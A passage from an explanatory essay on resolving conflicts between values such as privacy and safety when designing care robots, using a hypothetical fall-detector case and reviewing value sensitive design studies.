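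More than one device may meet the thresholds, and then the thresholds alone don't settle the choice. This matters little if the remaining devices are on a par in Chang's sense, because Peggy can then reasonably choose whichever she likes.

### Reinterpreting the value

Some conflicts disappear once people clarify what a value means. In a lecture reported by the Delft Design for Values Institute (2018), van de Poel asked whether privacy means controlling one's personal data or keeping parts of one's life hidden from view. The stick-figure camera might satisfy Peggy if she cares about control over her data, because it keeps no pictures that anyone could misuse, but it won't if she wants to walk from the bath to the bedroom without a lens pointing at her.

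Reinterpretation doesn't require the designer to weigh privacy against safety, but it assumes that the new interpretation still captures why the value mattered. Peggy is the best judge of that. If she says she was only worried that strangers would see her undressed, the designer has found a solution. But if he decides for her that she must have meant data protection, he has overruled her while claiming to protect her privacy.

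A real project adopted a solution much like the stick-figure camera. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, researchers interviewed 25 nurses and other medical workers and 22 care workers to guide the design of a robot. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, summarise how such staff responded to a case in which an older person needed monitoring in the bathroom but wanted privacy. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the person asked. The care workers thought they had to observe the person to do their job. The project's researchers then designed software that analyses the movement of a person's joints from camera images without storing them.

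That design reduces the risk that pictures will leak, and many people may prefer it. But the researchers interviewed staff and assumed that older people would share their families' goals, although Peggy and her son disagree.

### Technical innovation

Peggy's designer can also look for a device that reduces the conflict. Suppose he finds a radar sensor that detects movement by bouncing radio waves off her and produces no pictures. In tests it detects 92% of serious falls and gives two false alarms a month, and he can set it to send only alarms out of the flat. It passes every threshold. If it scores 9 for privacy, it also ranks first under the earlier weights, with a score of 9.1, and under maximin, so the methods that previously gave different answers now agree.

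The Delft institute's article *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* argues more generally that people can often redesign a practice, and the technology involved, instead of ranking one value above another. The institute's scientific director, Jeroen van den Hoven, warns against carelessly sacrificing privacy for security or security for privacy.

This is good advice, but the title's claim is too strong. At Peggy's rate of falling, the radar would miss about one more fall every ten years than the ordinary camera. Peggy could narrow that gap by also wearing the pendant. If the radar and pendant failed independently, together they would miss about 3% of serious falls, the same as the camera. But she might not want to wear a pendant, and better radar might cost more than she can afford. Berlin's view that genuine values can conflict fits her case better than the title's claim does.

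Designers can innovate without assuming anything about how values compare, but somebody has to invent something that works. They also need to check the test results, because engineers often test fall detectors with young volunteers who throw themselves onto mats, whereas Peggy may slide slowly off a chair. A radar that detects 92% of falls in a laboratory could detect a much smaller share in her flat.

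### Judgement

Finally, people can discuss the particular case and decide without a formula. Peggy's son might learn that cameras frighten her because she once had a stalker, and stop pressing for a camera. A privacy score wouldn't have shown him that reason. Relying on judgement assumes that people can have good reasons for a choice without measuring the values on a common scale.

The weakness is that others can't easily check a judgement. Two sensible designers might reach different conclusions about Peggy, and a designer who wants to sell cameras may be inclined to decide that she needs one. Writing down the reasons and showing them to Peggy would help.

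Van de Poel favours combining the methods, since none is enough by itself. In Peggy's case, it makes sense for designers to clarify what she means by privacy, then look for a device that meets all the thresholds. If several do, Peggy can choose. Trade-offs are more suitable for choices nobody feels strongly about, such as whether longer battery life is worth a slightly larger box.

### When many people will use the same robot

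A designer who makes a product for thousands of people can't draw up a hierarchy for each of them. In 2007 Jessica Miller and colleagues, who were designing software for sharing knowledge within a large company, proposed looking for "value dams" and "value flows". A dam is a feature that even a few people strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it because it may stop people using the product. A flow is a feature that many people welcome and designers should try to include.

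Suppose a survey of 200 older people finds that 20 would refuse any fall detector with a camera, while 150 would like to speak to someone through the device after a fall. The camera is a dam because some people strongly oppose it, and the voice link is a flow because many people want it. A designer who looked only at the camera's average rating might miss the 20 refusals, because the others' mild approval would outweigh them.

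The value dams and flows method lets a small minority block a feature, so designers have to ask why those people object and whether the feature would affect them. In separate flats, designers can sell a robot's camera as an optional extra. That won't work in the lounge of a care home, where one resident's camera films everyone. Designers also have to decide how many strong objections are enough to block a feature.

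### Putting values before utility

Integrative social robotics, an approach proposed by the philosopher Johanna Seibt, has a stricter rule that a project should aim first to preserve or strengthen ethical and cultural values, and only then consider usefulness. In *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, Fischer, Seibt and colleagues set out five principles. They treat the interaction between people and the robot as the product, and want experts from every relevant discipline involved from the beginning. Developers should also consider how an interaction looks to each participant and to society, and adjust it repeatedly to its context.

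The last principle includes a "non-replacement maxim", under which social robots may do only what humans should do but cannot. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that helps people in places too dangerous for human rescuers. A device that detects Peggy's falls would pass a similar test, because someone ought to notice them and nobody else is in the flat at three in the morning. If her son wanted the machine to chat with her so that he could stop phoning on Sundays, it would fail the test, because he is able to call her himself.

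The team applied the principles to a planned robot for a Danish care home. One proposed use was to offer residents water, because older people may lose their sense of thirst and become dehydrated. But after a researcher observed the home for 24 hours, the team found that carers already knew what residents liked to drink and when. Each unit had five or six residents, with two carers on each of the two day shifts and one at night. By the maxim, the case for a drinks robot in that home looks weak.

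A home with one carer for twenty residents might have a better case, because staff there can't offer everyone enough to drink. But the maxim then has the awkward consequence that a manager could make a robot acceptable by cutting staff until the carers can't cope. Much therefore depends on why people can't do something. A similar question applies to Hug, because carers can lift residents by hand, but many can't do it for years without hurting their backs. Fischer and colleagues accept that the maxim is far from clear-cut and say that its purpose is to start an ethical discussion.

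The rule helps most when a value conflicts with mere convenience, such as a slightly faster drinks round. It doesn't help the designer choose between Peggy's privacy and her safety, because both are values.

### When nothing passes

Suppose the radar detects only 75% of falls in Peggy's flat because her furniture blocks the signal. Then no device meets every threshold. The designer should tell Peggy, her son and the neighbour, and ask them whether the thresholds were right. Peggy might accept a lower detection rate now that she knows the alternatives. It would be wrong for the designer to lower the threshold secretly so that the project could go ahead.

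Designers can also change something other than the detector. Moving the sofa might give the radar a clearer view, and handrails or different medication might prevent some of the falls. The neighbour could phone at nine in the morning and six in the evening. The calls wouldn't detect a fall when it happened, but they would limit the wait for help to 15 hours.

Sometimes the best decision is not to use a robot. This option has drawbacks too, so the designer should compare it with the devices that failed. The pendant misses 40% of Peggy's serious falls, but wearing it is better than having no alarm, and she may well choose it. Because it failed the threshold, her son shouldn't rely on it as though it were a good detector. The ordinary camera fails because installing it would override Peggy's refusal, and the decision is hers if she understands the risk.

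A manufacturer in the same position has a harder choice, since it may have spent years on the robot. It could sell the robot to people whose needs the robot meets and say clearly who should not buy it. If there are no such people, the manufacturer should drop the robot.

### How the methods have worked in practice

Wageningen researchers tried value sensitive design on a robotic system for the agri-food sector. *A robot with human values* (Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gave the technical researchers a broader view of what the robot needed besides working well. It also reports five limitations. The method didn't make clear how to deal with conflicting values or when in a project to use it, and it was less effective when another company developed the technology. It also didn't allow for values that vary with time and place, and turning values into practical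 requirements was still difficult.

Designers struggle to decide when to resolve these conflicts because early in a project nobody knows how people will use the robot, and later it may be too expensive to change. Outsourcing can also limit what they can change. If a team buys a robot's camera and software from a supplier, it may be unable to add an off switch for the camera, even after learning that growers want one.

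Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues argue in *Value Change and Technological Design* that other design methods also tend to assume that the relevant values stay as they were when designers identified them. This can be a mistake, as when dairy farmers came to prize their cows' freedom after buying milking robots. Designers can't predict every such change, but they can return after a year and ask users again what they value.

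Interviews seem to reveal values that designers might miss. To study a robot that would remind nursing home residents about therapy and take them there, Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed 23 people, including residents, carers, therapists and relatives. They first asked participants open questions about each step of the journey, then gave them cards with 14 values and asked them to choose the three that mattered most for each step. Safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy were prominent, but participants also cared about calmness and collaboration, which earlier research had largely neglected.

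Participants may have mentioned calmness because it was on one of the cards. The finding about collaboration is more likely to reflect their own ideas, since no card mentioned it. The study shows what people said they wanted from a robot, but a robot built to match might still disappoint them.

Other researchers have tried to make relevant values easier to identify. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications, held two focus groups with experts on the ethics of technology, and built a website called the HRI Value Compass. Their review linked each value to ways a robot might help or harm it. For example, a robot can support connectedness by bringing people together or weaken it by replacing human company. They then piloted the website as a tool for identifying values, but did not test robots designed with it, so even a good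 result would not show that the tool leads to better robots.

The care version has had even less use. Yuan and colleagues found few practical applications of it, and *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports no known empirical study that followed the whole method. In a Delft engineering thesis from January 2026, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt was still working on how to put it into practice in robotics.

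Yuan and colleagues instead used Tronto's four qualities to review 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care. The robots could benefit residents, but they couldn't match a human carer's attentiveness. They also made extra work for carers and could limit carers' freedom to look after people well. These findings fit what happened with Pepper at Sakura, and suggest that the four qualities help researchers notice problems once a robot is in use. They don't show that designers who used the qualities in advance would have avoided those problems. The review left out purely quantitative studies, so we can't use it to judge how large the benefits or burdens were.

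### Who decides, and does it help?

Value sensitive design has no general rule for ranking the values it identifies. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe go further and say that a team can't carry it out properly without a clear way to establish which values to promote. Their own approach helps with this, but someone still has to decide the point of an activity. If pluralists are right, nobody will find a complete ranking, so it is unfair to blame the method for lacking one. It is fairer to criticize designers who present their own ranking as if it came from the interviews.

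Whom designers consult can affect the result as much as the method they use. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which carers and people receiving care named ten social values for care robots. Experts from the care and robot industries then ranked these values, placing technological innovation near the top and autonomy lower. Residents might have ranked them differently. Only five of the 23 participants in Zhong and Schmiedel's own study were residents, and the HRI Value Compass draws on publications whose authors all worked in North America or Western Europe. People with severe dementia are the hardest to consult, although robots such as Paro are often meant for them.

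The most serious gap is the lack of evidence that these methods improve people's lives. A broader view among researchers is welcome, but a team could hold excellent workshops and still build a robot that nobody uses. Researchers could test the methods fairly by giving several teams the same brief and budget, then randomly assigning half to use value sensitive design and half to spend the same time on ordinary user research. They would then put the robots into similar care homes and compare residents' and carers' lives a year later.

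Such a trial would be expensive, and it would need many teams, because one very good engineer could make either method look good. Design teams can collect weaker evidence for less money. Before building anything, they could write down which values they expect the robot to help and which it might harm, then ask the people affected to check those predictions after six months of use. For instance, the designer of Peggy's robot would have to count her falls and also ask her whether she still feels watched.
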